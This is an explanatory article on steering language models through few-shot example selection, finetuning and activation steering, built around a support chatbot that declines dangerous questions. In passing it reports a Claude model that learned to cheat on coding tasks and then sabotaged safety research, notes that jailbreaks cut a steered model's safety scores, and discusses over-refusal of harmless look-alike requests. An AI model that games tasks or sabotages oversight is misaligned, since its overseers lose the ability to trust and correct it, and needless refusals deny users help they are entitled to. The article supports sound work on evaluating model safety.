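# Few-shot example selection versus finetuning for steering language model behaviour

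## What few-shot prompting and finetuning each change

Few-shot prompting and finetuning are two ways to steer a language model, which means changing what it tends to write. A developer might want shorter answers, for example, or fewer instructions for committing crimes. In few-shot prompting, the developer puts a few worked examples, each an input with the wanted answer, into the text the model reads before it replies. This doesn't change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to any text. In finetuning, the developer changes the weights by training the model further on examples of the same kind, usually many more of them.

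Suppose a company that sells cleaning products runs a support chatbot. Most customers ask about stains and refunds, but occasionally someone asks which two products produce a poisonous gas when mixed, and some of these people are in distress. The company wants the chatbot to decline kindly and suggest somewhere useful, such as a poison helpline. With few-shot prompting, an employee writes about six examples of kind refusals to dangerous questions, adds a couple of harmless questions about bleach with ordinary answers, and has the software insert all of them before every customer's message. With finetuning, the employee collects a few hundred such exchanges, trains the model on them and deploys the new weights. The model then receives the customer's message without any examples.

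Both chatbots may give a customer the same reply, word for word. If θ stands for the original weights, θ′ for the finetuned ones and the upright bar for "given", the reply comes from different places:

- Few-shot prompting: P(answer | examples, question; θ)
- Finetuning: P(answer | question; θ′)

### How examples shift the next token

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again until the reply is complete. This loop produces everything a chatbot writes, including refusals.

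Each probability depends on all the earlier text, so examples in that text change it. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". Alone, the last fragment could continue with "born", "a" or "awarded". After the two complete sentences, OpenAI's GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". A change in a model's output caused by examples in its prompt is called in-context learning. The cleaning company's examples work the same way. Six dangerous questions answered with kind refusals make the opening words of a kind refusal more likely after a seventh dangerous question.

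IBM's *Few-shot steering of model behavior*, a demonstration of the company's steering toolkit, shows examples shortening a model's answer. When the prompt contained only a question about how many ounces are in a pint, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, replied with a full sentence. When the prompt also included eight curt answers as wanted examples and eight wordy ones as unwanted, it replied "16". It gave the same reply when the software randomly drew twelve of each from two example pools of 32. Random selection is the baseline that more sophisticated selection methods have to beat. The demonstration covers only one question, but it shows that a small amount of text can be enough to change how a model answers.

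The examples affect the model's output only while they are in the prompt. The weights don't change, so without the examples the model gives the same probabilities as before. The company therefore has to send the examples with every message and pay for the model to process them, though prompt caching (reusing the computation for the unchanged start of a prompt) lowers the price.

### What finetuning does to the weights

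Supervised finetuning, the ordinary kind, starts from a question x and a target answer y made of T tokens. The training software measures how improbable the model finds the target:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; θ)

The finetuning loss is the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens. A target token that the model gives a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6 to the sum, one at 0.5 adds 0.69, and one at 1 adds nothing. Gradient descent moves each weight slightly in the direction that would lower the loss. After many passes over the training set, the kind refusal becomes a likely continuation even without examples in the prompt.

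The loss formula includes only the questions and answers that the employee collected. If every answer is a refusal, finetuning can lower the loss quite well by making refusals more likely after any question, so the set should also include the harmless questions about bleach.

Full finetuning of a large model takes a lot of memory, since every weight may change. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small correction that is added to them. For a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the correction is the product BA of two smaller matrices. If B has 4,096 rows and eight columns, and A has eight rows and 4,096 columns, they hold 65,536 numbers in total, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million in W. B starts at zero, so the model behaves as before until training begins. After training, the developer can add BA into W permanently, or keep it in a small separate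 file and swap it in and out. LoRA is less flexible than full finetuning, because BA in this example can change W in at most eight independent directions.

Preference tuning needs a pair of answers to each question, one better than the other. For the chatbot, the better answer might be a kind refusal and the worse one a curt refusal, a distinction that is easier to teach by comparing answers than by giving one to copy. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common version, compares the model being trained with a frozen copy from before training. It computes d, the increase in the better answer's log-probability since then minus the increase in the worse answer's. The loss is −log σ(βd), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1 and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy. The loss falls as the better answer becomes more likely relative to the worse one.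 Either people or a model can judge which answer is better. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 13*, Anthropic's Constitutional AI of 2022 had a model criticize and revise its own outputs against a written list of principles and also produce the preference data, alongside supervised finetuning.

### In-context learning as inference

Researchers still dispute why a frozen model responds so usefully to examples. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue that this ability is an expected result of pretraining, because a model that learns to predict many kinds of text has to use the earlier tokens to adapt to the kind in front of it. There are two main accounts of what that adaptation consists of.

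Xie and colleagues treat it as Bayesian inference. Pretraining, the first long training on a mass of documents, leaves the model with a stock of latent concepts, such as "short biography giving name, then nationality". A prompt is evidence about which concept is in play, and the prediction is an average over concepts, each weighted by its probability given the prompt:

P(output | prompt) = Σ P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

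As a prompt gains examples, the model gives more weight to the concept they share. Xie and colleagues proved that predictions become optimal in the limit of many examples if each example provides more information about the concept than the prompt's unusual format removes. Consistent with this, the accuracy of small networks trained on synthetic data rose with the number and length of examples. The proof assumes that the model has learned its training distribution perfectly and that the desired task is among the concepts in that distribution. No one can check either assumption for a commercial chatbot.

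The most exact support comes from Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*. They trained small transformers, the network design behind nearly all language models, on artificial sequences for which they could compute the ideal Bayesian predictor. In one test, a different hidden code scrambled the symbols in each sequence. After 1,024 tokens, the ideal predictor lost 0.038 bits per token compared with one given full information about the source. Eight-layer transformers lost 0.040, and two-layer ones lost 0.134 to 0.143. On sequences from outside the training family, theory predicted a lasting loss of 2.237 bits, close to the transformer's 2.309. So training on next tokens can produce something very close to Bayesian inference. It is harder to tell whether this happens with human language, because nobody knows the true probabilities. Without them, as *The Bayesian Geometry of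 Transformer Attention* (2025) points out, Bayesian computation and learned rules of thumb look alike.

For steering, the most useful version of the account replaces tasks with personas. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 yes-or-no answers from a psychopathic, narcissistic or similarly unwelcome character and measured how often the next answer was in character. They modelled the log-odds of the persona as

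log-odds = b + γN^(1−α)

where N is the number of examples, b is the model's initial leaning, and γ and α describe how fast evidence builds up, with diminishing returns. Take invented values of b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Four examples then give the persona a probability of 12%, sixteen give 50% and thirty-six give 88%. The curve is S-shaped: little happens for a while, then behaviour flips within a few dozen examples. Across five personas the fitted model's predictions for held-out conditions correlated with the real probabilities at 0.98. The fit is to averages over many questions, on models of seven to nine billion parameters, and it allows only for one persona and its opposite. Within those bounds it explains why a handful of examples may do for the support chatbot, which already leans towards refusing, when a behaviour that safety training has suppressed may take dozens.

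The same idea extends to finetuning. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. Anthropic, where they work, uses this account to explain emergent misalignment, such as when a Claude model that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research.

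Direct evidence contradicts a strict Bayesian reading of in-context learning. Suppose a model has the results of fifty patients in its prompt and must predict the next one. If it first generates a few more patients from its own predictions, these add no information, so a Bayesian learner's forecast would stay the same on average. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, ran checks of this kind on Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The forecasts held steady over short runs of invented data but drifted over longer ones. Those models are now old, but a survey of such critiques in *Position* (2026) reaches a similar view of later work: training can make a model's updating more coherent, but coherence isn't guaranteed by default. Inference about personas is therefore best treated as a good approximation to average behaviour, which does not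 justify treating a model's stated odds as those of a careful statistician.

### In-context learning as a step of training

On the rival account, reading the examples does inside the network roughly what finetuning would do to it. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, considered a linear model that predicts y as Wx. One step of gradient descent on N examples changes W by

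ΔW = −(η/N) × Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢᵀ

where η is the step size. They showed that one simplified attention layer (attention is the part of a transformer that combines information across tokens) can output exactly (W + ΔW)x for a new x, with the examples sitting in its input and no weight changing. When they trained such layers on regression problems, the weights came out matching the construction. They expected their result to explain only "a limited part of a complex process".

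The resemblance between in-context learning and gradient descent does seem to be limited. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, looked for it in LLaMA-7B, which was trained on ordinary text. Gradient descent on a batch averages over the examples, so their order cannot matter, yet reordering the examples in a prompt changed LLaMA's output considerably. The hand-built construction also needs some weight matrices to be more than 99.99% zeros, and LLaMA's have far fewer. Finetuning on eight examples reached only 42% accuracy at sorting news stories by topic, against 69% with 512 examples, and prompting mostly did better than finetuning when both used the same few examples. Shen and colleagues suspect that examples in a prompt help the model recognize a task it already knows, which is consistent with the inference account.

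A later result is exact but makes a weaker claim. Let a be the signal that attention passes on for a token of the customer's question when no examples are present, and a′ the signal when they are. The next layer multiplies the signal by its weights W. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, point out that adding the patch

ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

to those weights reproduces the effect of the examples perfectly, since (W + ΔW)a = Wa′. They confirmed the equality to about one part in a million in a ten-layer transformer trained on regression, and Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, proved versions for current model designs. The network never computes this patch; it is a way of redescribing what the network does. And the patch contains a, so it differs from token to token. A set of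 examples in the prompt thus amounts to a fresh small edit of the weights for every token, where finetuning makes one edit for all of them. A single fixed patch can only approximate the prompt.

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, taught 18 open models artificial languages through both in-context examples and finetuning, using the same set of up to 1,024 strings for each method. Models that had only partly learned a language assigned similar relative probabilities to strings under both methods, but these probabilities diverged as the models learned it better. Finetuning generally did better on new strings from the same language, and the two methods did equally well on strings from different languages.

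### Activation steering, a third option

A developer with access to a model's internals can also steer it without adding examples to the prompt or training the weights. Activation steering adds a vector w to the model's internal state h while it runs, so that h becomes h + mw, where m sets the strength. A simple way to find w is to average the internal states over texts that show the wanted behaviour and subtract the average over texts that do not. Bigelow and colleagues found that this adds a term proportional to m to the log-odds in their formula, so the vector can replace some of the examples. Steering worked only in one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect in one small model, phi-4-mini. Like a prompt, the vector affects the model only while the software supplies it.

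### Measuring whether steering worked

Research on steering for safety repeatedly uses four measures. The table lists them with the scores of two imaginary chatbots, one that refuses every message and one that answers every message.

| Measure | What it records | Refuses everything | Answers everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance rate | Share of harmful requests that the model fulfils | 0% | 100% |
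| Over-refusal | Share of harmless but harmful-looking requests that it refuses | 100% | 0% |
| Relevance of the answer | How well the reply deals with what the person asked | Poor | Good |
| Retained general ability | Scores on unrelated tests, compared with those before steering | Near zero | Unchanged |

A chatbot that refuses every request has a harmful compliance rate of zero, the best possible score, but it is useless. A company that looked only at this rate could ship it.

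Measured compliance depends on the scoring method. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé give the example of a model that over-refuses by not explaining how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They score compliance in two ways. They count replies that lack a stock refusal phrase, and they have Llama Guard 2, a model built to detect harmful content, rate the replies. The cleaning company's kind refusal might contain no stock phrase, and the first method would then count it as compliance.

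Two steering vectors can reduce unsafe replies equally but have opposite effects on coherence. In *SAFESTEER*, Ghosh, Ziser and colleagues (2025) steered Llama-3-8B away from unsafe replies about adult content with two vectors built using different harmless text. Both cut the share of unsafe replies from 87.5% to zero. The coherence score fell from 2.5 to 1.4 when the harmless text consisted of counterparts GPT-4 had written for the harmful questions, but rose from 2.7 to 3.5 when it consisted of general everyday instructions.

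General ability can also collapse unnoticed. One of the vectors that Goyal and Daumé tried on Qwen-7B-Instruct raised the model's safety score on harmful requests from 0.88 to 0.93, but lowered its accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, from 62% to 33%. Another of their methods, on Llama-8B-Instruct, did very well on the usual checks. Compliance with harmless but alarming requests rose from 43% to 100%, MMLU accuracy fell by one point, and safety on plainly worded harmful requests fell from 0.97 to 0.94. But when the same harmful requests were preceded by jailbreaks, texts designed to get round a model's safeguards, the method lowered safety from 0.55 to 0.30. A harmful compliance rate therefore means little unless it is reported with how the requests were worded.

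## How to choose examples for the prompt

To steer a model with examples, a developer collects candidate questions, labels them with the desired answers, chooses a few, puts them in order and assembles the prompt. Each step can change the result. In *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) tested GPT-3 with each of five random sets of examples for judging whether film reviews were positive, and its accuracy ranged from 86.9% to 95.8%.

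Methods for choosing examples fall into two groups. Adaptive selection picks examples separately for each query, so a question about fumes gets different examples from a question about stains. Other methods search once, in advance, for a fixed set to use with every query. Researchers developed most of these methods on tasks with a right answer, such as trivia and arithmetic, and often on models that are now old. Refusals raise a further problem about what the pool of candidate examples contains.

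### Which examples to label

For the cleaning company, labelling is the expensive step, because an employee has to write a good reply to every question in the pool. Suppose the company has 3,000 past messages and time to answer 100 of them. Su, Kasai and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Annotation Makes Language Models Better Few-Shot Learners*, call the choice of those 100 selective annotation. Their method, vote-k, looks for messages that resemble many others without resembling each other:

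1. Compute an embedding of each message, which is a list of numbers standing for the text, such that texts of similar meaning have similar lists. Draw an arrow from each message to its 150 nearest neighbours.
2. Score each unlabelled message u by the unlabelled messages v that point to it: score(u) = Σ 10^(−n(v)), where n(v) is the number of already chosen messages that v also points to.
3. Choose the message with the highest score, recompute the scores and repeat until a tenth of the budget (here ten messages) is spent.
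4. Label those ten, put them in a prompt and have the model answer all the other messages. Record its confidence in each answer, measured by the average log-probability of the tokens.
5. Sort the remaining messages by confidence into 100 equal groups, discard the ten most confident groups and take the highest-scoring message from each of the other 90.

In step 2, a neighbour counts as 1 if it points to no chosen message, 0.1 if it points to one and 0.01 if it points to two. Once one of many near-identical refund questions is in the pool, the others therefore count for much less.

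Across ten datasets, vote-k beat random labelling by an average of 5.2 percentage points with 100 labels and 5.8 with 18. On six of the ten tasks, 18 chosen examples did better than 100 random ones. A faster version without steps 4 and 5 lost only about one point on the three tasks where Su and colleagues compared them. The gains also depended on how the software then drew the prompt's examples from the 100. When it drew them at random instead of by similarity, the vote-k pool scored 62.5% on a test of choosing sensible story endings, against 63.2% for the random pool, and 35.6% against 43.8% on a dialogue task. A varied pool contains unusual examples, which probably help only when the query resembles them.

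Vote-k also has a drawback in safety work. It tends to select messages with many neighbours, so it may miss the few dangerous questions among thousands about stains. The company would do better to find the dangerous questions separately and label all of them.

The replies in the examples need care too. On classification tasks, as *When Context Sticks* (2026) notes, replacing the correct labels in a prompt with random ones often lowers accuracy only modestly, perhaps because the examples mainly show the format and the possible labels. The replies matter more when the examples teach a manner of refusing, because the replies themselves contain the behaviour.

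### Choosing by similarity

The simplest adaptive method is nearest-neighbour retrieval. Liu and colleagues computed an embedding for every question in the pool in advance. When a query arrived, they embedded it, compared it with each stored question and put the k most similar ones in the prompt with their answers. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

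sim(q, x) = (q · x) / (‖q‖ ‖x‖)

The cosine is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions people typed into Google, GPT-3 answered 28.6% correctly with 64 random examples and 41.6% with the 64 examples nearest to the question being asked. Enlarging the pool from 1,000 questions to 70,000 raised the score with the nearest examples but hardly changed it with random ones.

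This gain depends on the encoder used to retrieve the examples. On TriviaQA, another trivia test, retrieval with a general-purpose encoder did worse than random selection (57.5% against 59.2%), while retrieval with one trained to judge whether sentences mean the same thing reached 62.4%. Some of the retrieved examples also contained facts that helped GPT-3 answer the question. Examples of polite refusals supply no such facts, so a developer should not expect a gain of 13 points from retrieving them.

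### Trading similarity against diversity

The nearest neighbours of a query are often near-copies of each other. To avoid wasting space in the prompt, Ye, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Complementary Explanations for Effective In-Context Learning*, chose examples one at a time and penalized each candidate for resembling those already chosen. The next pick is the candidate x with the highest

score(x) = λ × sim(q, x) − (1 − λ) × max sim(x, x′)

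where the maximum runs over the examples x′ chosen so far, and λ sets the balance between similarity and diversity. Suppose a customer asks the cleaning company's chatbot which of its products make a poisonous gas together, and the pool has four candidates (the similarities are invented):

| Candidate | Similarity to the query | Similarity to A | Score after A, with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Which cleaners give off toxic fumes when combined?" | 0.90 | – | Already chosen |
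| B: "What cleaners release toxic fumes if you combine them?" | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.440 − 0.475 = −0.035 |
| C: "How much drain cleaner would kill someone?" | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.300 − 0.100 = 0.200 |
| D: "How do I kill the mould around my bath?" | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.200 − 0.050 = 0.150 |

Both methods choose A first. Selecting by similarity alone then picks B, which rewords A, while the balanced rule picks C, a different kind of dangerous question. The balanced rule would pick B instead of C only if λ were above about 0.73, and D only if λ were below about 0.33.

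In tests on a 2022 OpenAI model, Ye and colleagues got the best results with λ at 0.5 or 0.6. On school arithmetic problems, accuracy was 66.7% with similarity alone, 63.5% with diversity alone and 68.2% with the two weighted equally. They attribute the gain to examples that complement each other. When half of the examples used only addition and half only multiplication, another model solved 52.0% of the problems that needed both, compared with 50.3% and 50.1% when all the examples used the same operation. These gains are small, but the method takes so little compute that it may still be worth using.

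### Training a retriever on the model's own feedback

Similarity is only a stand-in for what the developer wants, which is an example that makes the right answer more likely. Rubin, Herzig and Berant (2021), in *Learning To Retrieve Prompts for In-Context Learning*, measured that directly and trained a retriever on the measurements:

1. For each labelled example, with question x and answer y, use a keyword search to find 50 others whose answers resemble y.
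2. Put each of the 50, in turn, in a prompt before x and have a language model compute s(e) = P(y | e, x), the probability of the right answer given that one example e.
3. Mark the five examples with the highest s as positive and the five with the lowest as negative.
4. Train two small encoders, one for queries and one for examples, so that a query's embedding has a large inner product with those of its positive examples.
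5. When a new query arrives, encode it and retrieve the examples with the largest inner products.

The loss in step 4 compares one positive example e⁺ with a batch of others, e⁻:

loss = −log [ exp(sim(x, e⁺)) / (exp(sim(x, e⁺)) + Σ exp(sim(x, e⁻))) ]

It approaches zero as the positive example's similarity pulls ahead of the rest.

Rubin and colleagues tested the retriever on three tasks that turn a sentence into formal steps or commands. With GPT-Neo, an open model of 2.7 billion parameters, random examples gave accuracies of 1.7%, 7.3% and 8.9% on the three tasks. Keyword retrieval raised these to 26.0%, 52.9% and 46.1%, and the trained retriever to 31.9%, 64.2% and 54.3%. A small model can score examples for a larger one, but the method still needs a model that reports probabilities and a large pool of examples (theirs had 16,000 to 44,000).

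P(y | e, x) also suits refusals less well than formal commands, because it measures the probability of one particular wording and there are many good ways to decline a request. A retriever trained on it might learn to fetch examples that share the target's phrasing rather than the judgement behind it.

### Selecting first, then ranking whole arrangements

A retriever that scores examples singly ignores how they work together. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Adaptive In-Context Learning*, added a second stage. They retrieved the 30 nearest neighbours of a query, drew ten random arrangements of eight examples from them, and ran the model on the query with each arrangement. They kept the arrangement c with the lowest entropy:

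H(c) = −Σ P(y | c, x) log₂ P(y | c, x)

The sum runs over the possible answers y. Suppose the only answers are "refuse" and "answer". An arrangement of examples that gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and one that gives 0.6 and 0.4 has an entropy of 0.97 bits, so the method selects the first. The reasoning, which comes from data compression, is that good examples should allow a short encoding of the correct answer. Since the correct answer is unknown when the query arrives, Wu and colleagues used the expected length under the model's own probabilities, which means choosing the arrangement that makes the model most confident.

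On eight tasks with GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, this method averaged 60.2%. Nearest neighbours alone averaged 58.1% and random examples 43.1%, so the first stage accounts for most of the gain. The second stage requires ten runs of the model for each query, but tries only ten of about 236 billion possible arrangements. Confidence is also a risky guide for safety, since a chatbot can refuse needlessly with high confidence.

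### Meta-Sel, a cheap learned score

Wang and Jia (2026), in *Meta-Sel*, went in the opposite direction and used no language model for choosing examples. Their method is for sorting messages into categories, such as the 77 kinds of question in a banking dataset. It estimates the probability that a candidate belongs to the same category as the query:

P(same category) = σ(w₁ × similarity + w₂ × length ratio + b)

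Here σ is the same function as in the DPO loss. The similarity is a cosine between word counts, adjusted to emphasize rarer words, and the length ratio is the candidate's length divided by the query's. The weights come from logistic regression on up to 18,000 pairs, made by matching 60 labelled messages with 300 others. For a new query, the software scores every candidate in the pool and takes the top five.

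Wang and Jia compared twelve approaches on five open models with 4 to 20 billion parameters. On the banking data, Meta-Sel averaged 86.3%, the best method based on reinforcement learning 84.8%, and random selection 53.6%. Learning contributed little to Meta-Sel's result, because the learned weight on length was close to zero in every dataset and the method ranked examples almost as plain word similarity would. In a test on Qwen3-8B, word similarity alone scored 91.9% and the full method 92.3%, a difference smaller than some of the variation between repeated runs.

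Meta-Sel's one clear failure was on a dataset with 150 fine-grained categories, where GPT-OSS-20B scored 84.6% with Meta-Sel's examples and 91.6% with random ones. Wang and Jia attribute this to requests such as "set a reminder" and "set a timer", which look alike but belong to different categories, so the most similar examples can point to the wrong label. The same problem can occur with a harmless question that looks dangerous.

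### Finding one fixed set

A fixed set of examples needs no selection when a query arrives, and the service can cache the computation for it. The employee can also read everything the model will see before a customer's message. The simplest way to find a set is to draw several sets at random, test each on held-out questions and keep the best. Wu and colleagues did this with ten sets and averaged 51.3%, against 42.8% for a single random set.

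Testing every set is out of the question, since a pool of 200 examples contains about 2.5 billion sets of five. Purohit, V and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Efficient Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning*, treat the search as a bandit problem, named after a gambler deciding which slot machines to try. Each set is a machine, and trying it means running the model on 20 validation questions with that set in the prompt. Their method, CASE, predicts the accuracy of a set S as

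ρ(S) = Σ αᵢ × simᵢ

where the sum covers the examples in the set, simᵢ is example i's average similarity to the validation questions, and αᵢ is a weight learned from the trials so far. One trial therefore improves the predictions for every other set that shares an example with it. The search runs as follows:

1. Start with ten random sets as the current leaders.
2. Draw new sets at random and keep the five with the highest predictions as challengers. If the best challenger's prediction beats that of the weakest leader, swap them.
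3. Find the leader and challenger whose order is most in doubt. The measure of doubt is ρ(challenger) − ρ(leader) + W, where W is a margin for uncertainty in the predictions.
4. Try the set that would most reduce this uncertainty, then refit the weights α by least squares.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the measure in step 3 falls to 0.1 or below.

On the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, CASE needed 480 model calls (24 trials of 20 questions each), while EXPLORA, an earlier search method, needed 3,619. GPT-3.5-turbo solved 79.9% of the problems with the set from CASE, 77.9% with the set from EXPLORA, 67.8% with random examples and 53.1% with nearest neighbours. Purohit and colleagues had run the search on Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, so at least some good sets transfer between models. On a test of commonsense reasoning, EXPLORA did slightly better than CASE (85.7% against 84.5%). The formula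 for ρ adds up each example's separate contribution, so it cannot represent two examples that help only in combination.

CASE can also be combined with adaptive selection. The search supplies ten good sets of examples, and the software picks the set most similar to each query. This reached 87.5% on GSM8K, but the model also answered each problem several times and took the most common answer. That technique by itself raised the score of nearest-neighbour selection from 53.1% to 80.2%.

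A company using CASE for safety would have to reward normal answers to harmless questions as well as refusals of dangerous ones. Twenty questions are also too few to detect a harmful reply that occurs once in a hundred replies.

The methods differ mainly in what they need beforehand and in how much they add to each query:

| Method | Chooses for | Needs in advance | Extra work per query |
|---|---|---|---|
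| Nearest neighbours | Each query | Labelled pool and its embeddings | One embedding and a search |
| Similarity against diversity | Each query | The same, plus a value for λ | The same, plus comparisons between candidates |
| Trained retriever | Each query | Thousands of labelled examples and a model that reports probabilities | One encoding and a search |
| Select-then-rank | Each query | Labelled pool and a short list of possible answers | A search and about ten model runs |
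| Meta-Sel | Each query | Pool sorted into categories | A word comparison with each candidate |
| CASE | All queries | Labelled pool, validation questions and hundreds of model calls | None |

### Putting the examples in order

The same examples can work well in one order and badly in another. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, put four film-review examples in all 24 possible orders and tested each on models from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 families. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%, no better than guessing. Adding examples did not remove this variation. Good orders also did not carry over between models. One order scored 88.7% on the largest GPT-2 model but 51.6% on the next largest.

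Most of the bad orders made the model give nearly the same label to everything. Lu and colleagues used this symptom to find good orders without any extra labelled data. They had the model generate new test questions, discarded the labels it gave them, and ran every order on those questions. They then preferred orders with a high value of

entropy = −Σ pᵥ log pᵥ

where pᵥ is the share of the questions that received label v. This raised accuracy by 13% in relative terms across eleven tasks. It may seem to conflict with Wu and colleagues' preference for low entropy, but the two measure different things. Lu and colleagues want a mixture of labels across many questions, while Wu and colleagues want a confident answer to one.

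The order of the examples did not always matter so much, even in older models. When Liu and colleagues reordered the retrieved examples for GPT-3 on Natural Questions, its score stayed between 41.6% and 42.8%.

The order of examples still affects accuracy in newer models, but the effect is mostly modest. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten sets of examples in ten orders each, on open models with up to 27 billion parameters and on GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-5. On average, accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 2.0 points across orderings of the same set and 2.3 points across different sets. On GPT-5 nano, order mattered slightly more than the choice of examples (2.3 points against 2.0). With a standard deviation of two points, the best and worst of ten orders would typically be about six points apart. The study did not include the leading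 commercial models, where the effect could be smaller.

Once the set of examples is fixed, the developer can choose their order by testing several on held-out questions. In Li and colleagues' classification tasks, the best of 16 to 32 random orders was over 98% as accurate as the best order they could find using the test answers. About 250 held-out questions were enough to identify the best of the random orders. The best order for one set of mathematics problems did no better than average on another, so the developer has to repeat the test for each task.

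Adaptive selection changes the examples from query to query, so developers need a general rule for ordering them. Su and colleagues put the most similar example last, next to the query, as do Rubin and colleagues, because models tend to give more weight to recent text. *SMMILE* (2025) reports this recency bias in models that answer medical questions about images. However, the rule isn't reliable, as Liu and colleagues found that it improved results on Natural Questions but slightly worsened them on two other tests.

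### Why refusals need harmless look-alikes

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) illustrates over-refusal with "How to kill a python process", which is a question about stopping a computer program. A prompt full of refusals can encourage this mistake because, if in-context learning works like inference, several rules may fit the same examples:

| Possible rule | Dangerous question, refused | Refund question, answered | Mould question, answered |
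|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | Fits | Conflicts | Conflicts |
| Refuse anything about killing or poison | Fits | Fits | Conflicts |
| Refuse only dangerous requests | Fits | Fits | Fits |

Six refusals of dangerous questions fit three rules equally well, namely refusing every question, refusing any question that sounds dangerous, and refusing only questions that are dangerous, which is the intended rule. Adding an answered question about refunds rules out the first. Separating the second from the third requires an answered question that sounds dangerous but is harmless, such as how to kill mould.

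Suppose refund questions have already ruled out the first rule, and the model gives the second a probability of 40% and the third 60%. Suppose a normal answer to the mould question has a probability of 0.05 under the second rule and 0.95 under the third. After that one example, the probability of the second rule falls to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.57), or about 3%, whereas a seventh refusal would have left it at 40%. These numbers are invented, and real models follow such arithmetic only roughly.

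Some safety prompts use only refusals and similar replies as examples. *V-DEAL* (2026) describes one for models that answer questions about videos. The prompt has eight examples written by GPT-4.1, each pairing a harmful question with a safe reply, followed by an instruction to show "the same safety behaviour" on the new question. None of the examples shows how to answer a harmless question.

Similarity-based selection can make the imbalance worse, because it compares questions without considering their answers. In the earlier example, D was the only harmless question, and neither similarity nor the balanced rule picked it second. Wu and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the share of retrieved examples that had the same label as the query, which suggests that models partly copy the majority label. Copying helps when that label is right, but a customer who asks how to kill moths in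 a wardrobe could retrieve mostly refused questions about killing.

A quota is a simple fix. *GPT-FinRE* (2023), a system for extracting relations between companies, people and other entities from financial text, added random examples of every possible class to the ones it retrieved. The cleaning company could similarly retrieve the three nearest refused questions and the three nearest answered ones. This works only if the employee has written enough look-alikes. Otherwise, the nearest answered question might be about refunds.

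The wording of the refusals also matters. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates a safe reply into a refusal statement, such as "I can't help with that", and the reasons for it. Models finetuned on stock refusal statements relied more on surface cues and refused more harmless requests. Finetuning on the reasons alone reduced these false refusals and rarely made the models less safe. Using only the reasons in prompt examples had a similar benefit. The company's examples should therefore explain the danger and mention the poison helpline rather than open with a stock apology.

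The evidence for putting look-alikes in the prompt is less direct. It consists of the argument about competing rules, the effects of copied labels and results from finetuning. *FalseReject* (2025) reports that adding finetuning data designed to reduce over-refusal made models answer more harmless requests. A developer should therefore test the finished prompt on both dangerous questions and harmless look-alikes.

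### Assembling the prompt

The prompt usually starts with a short instruction, followed by the examples in a uniform format and then the customer's message in the same format with the answer left blank. If the examples don't all fit, the software can drop the least similar ones, as Rubin and colleagues did, but it should drop them evenly from the refused and answered groups. It should also avoid always putting a refusal last, because recency bias could then make the model refuse a borderline question. For a fixed set, the company can choose the order by testing a few dozen arrangements and counting the errors in each, both dangerous questions answered and harmless ones refused.

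## When chosen examples beat random ones

Researchers who invent a selection method usually report that it beats random selection. The gain may not carry over to another developer's chatbot, because it depends on the model, the number of examples, the task and how the researchers ran the comparison. Random selection is also a stronger baseline than it sounds, since anyone can draw several random sets and keep the best.

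### Running a fair test

Suppose the cleaning company uses one of these methods to choose eight examples, and the chatbot then handles 74% of the test questions properly, kindly declining the dangerous ones and answering the rest. With eight other examples drawn at random, it handles 70%. The four-point difference means little, because another random draw might have given 65% or 78%.

The employee should therefore draw many random sets. Imagine that their scores average 70 with a standard deviation of 5 and follow a normal curve. The chosen set lies 0.8 standard deviations above the average:

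z = (74 − 70) / 5 = 0.8

About 21% of random sets would beat the chosen one. Two random sets would differ by at least four points 57% of the time. The average of only a few random sets is also imprecise. Its standard error is 2.2 points with five sets (5/√5) and 0.9 with thirty.

The chosen and random sets must contain the same number of examples and come from the same pool. Otherwise the method may get credit for a larger prompt or better-written replies. The comparison should also allow for effort. Some methods try out dozens of sets on labelled questions, and a developer could spend the same trials on random sets. The expected score of the best of n random sets is

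best = average + c × standard deviation

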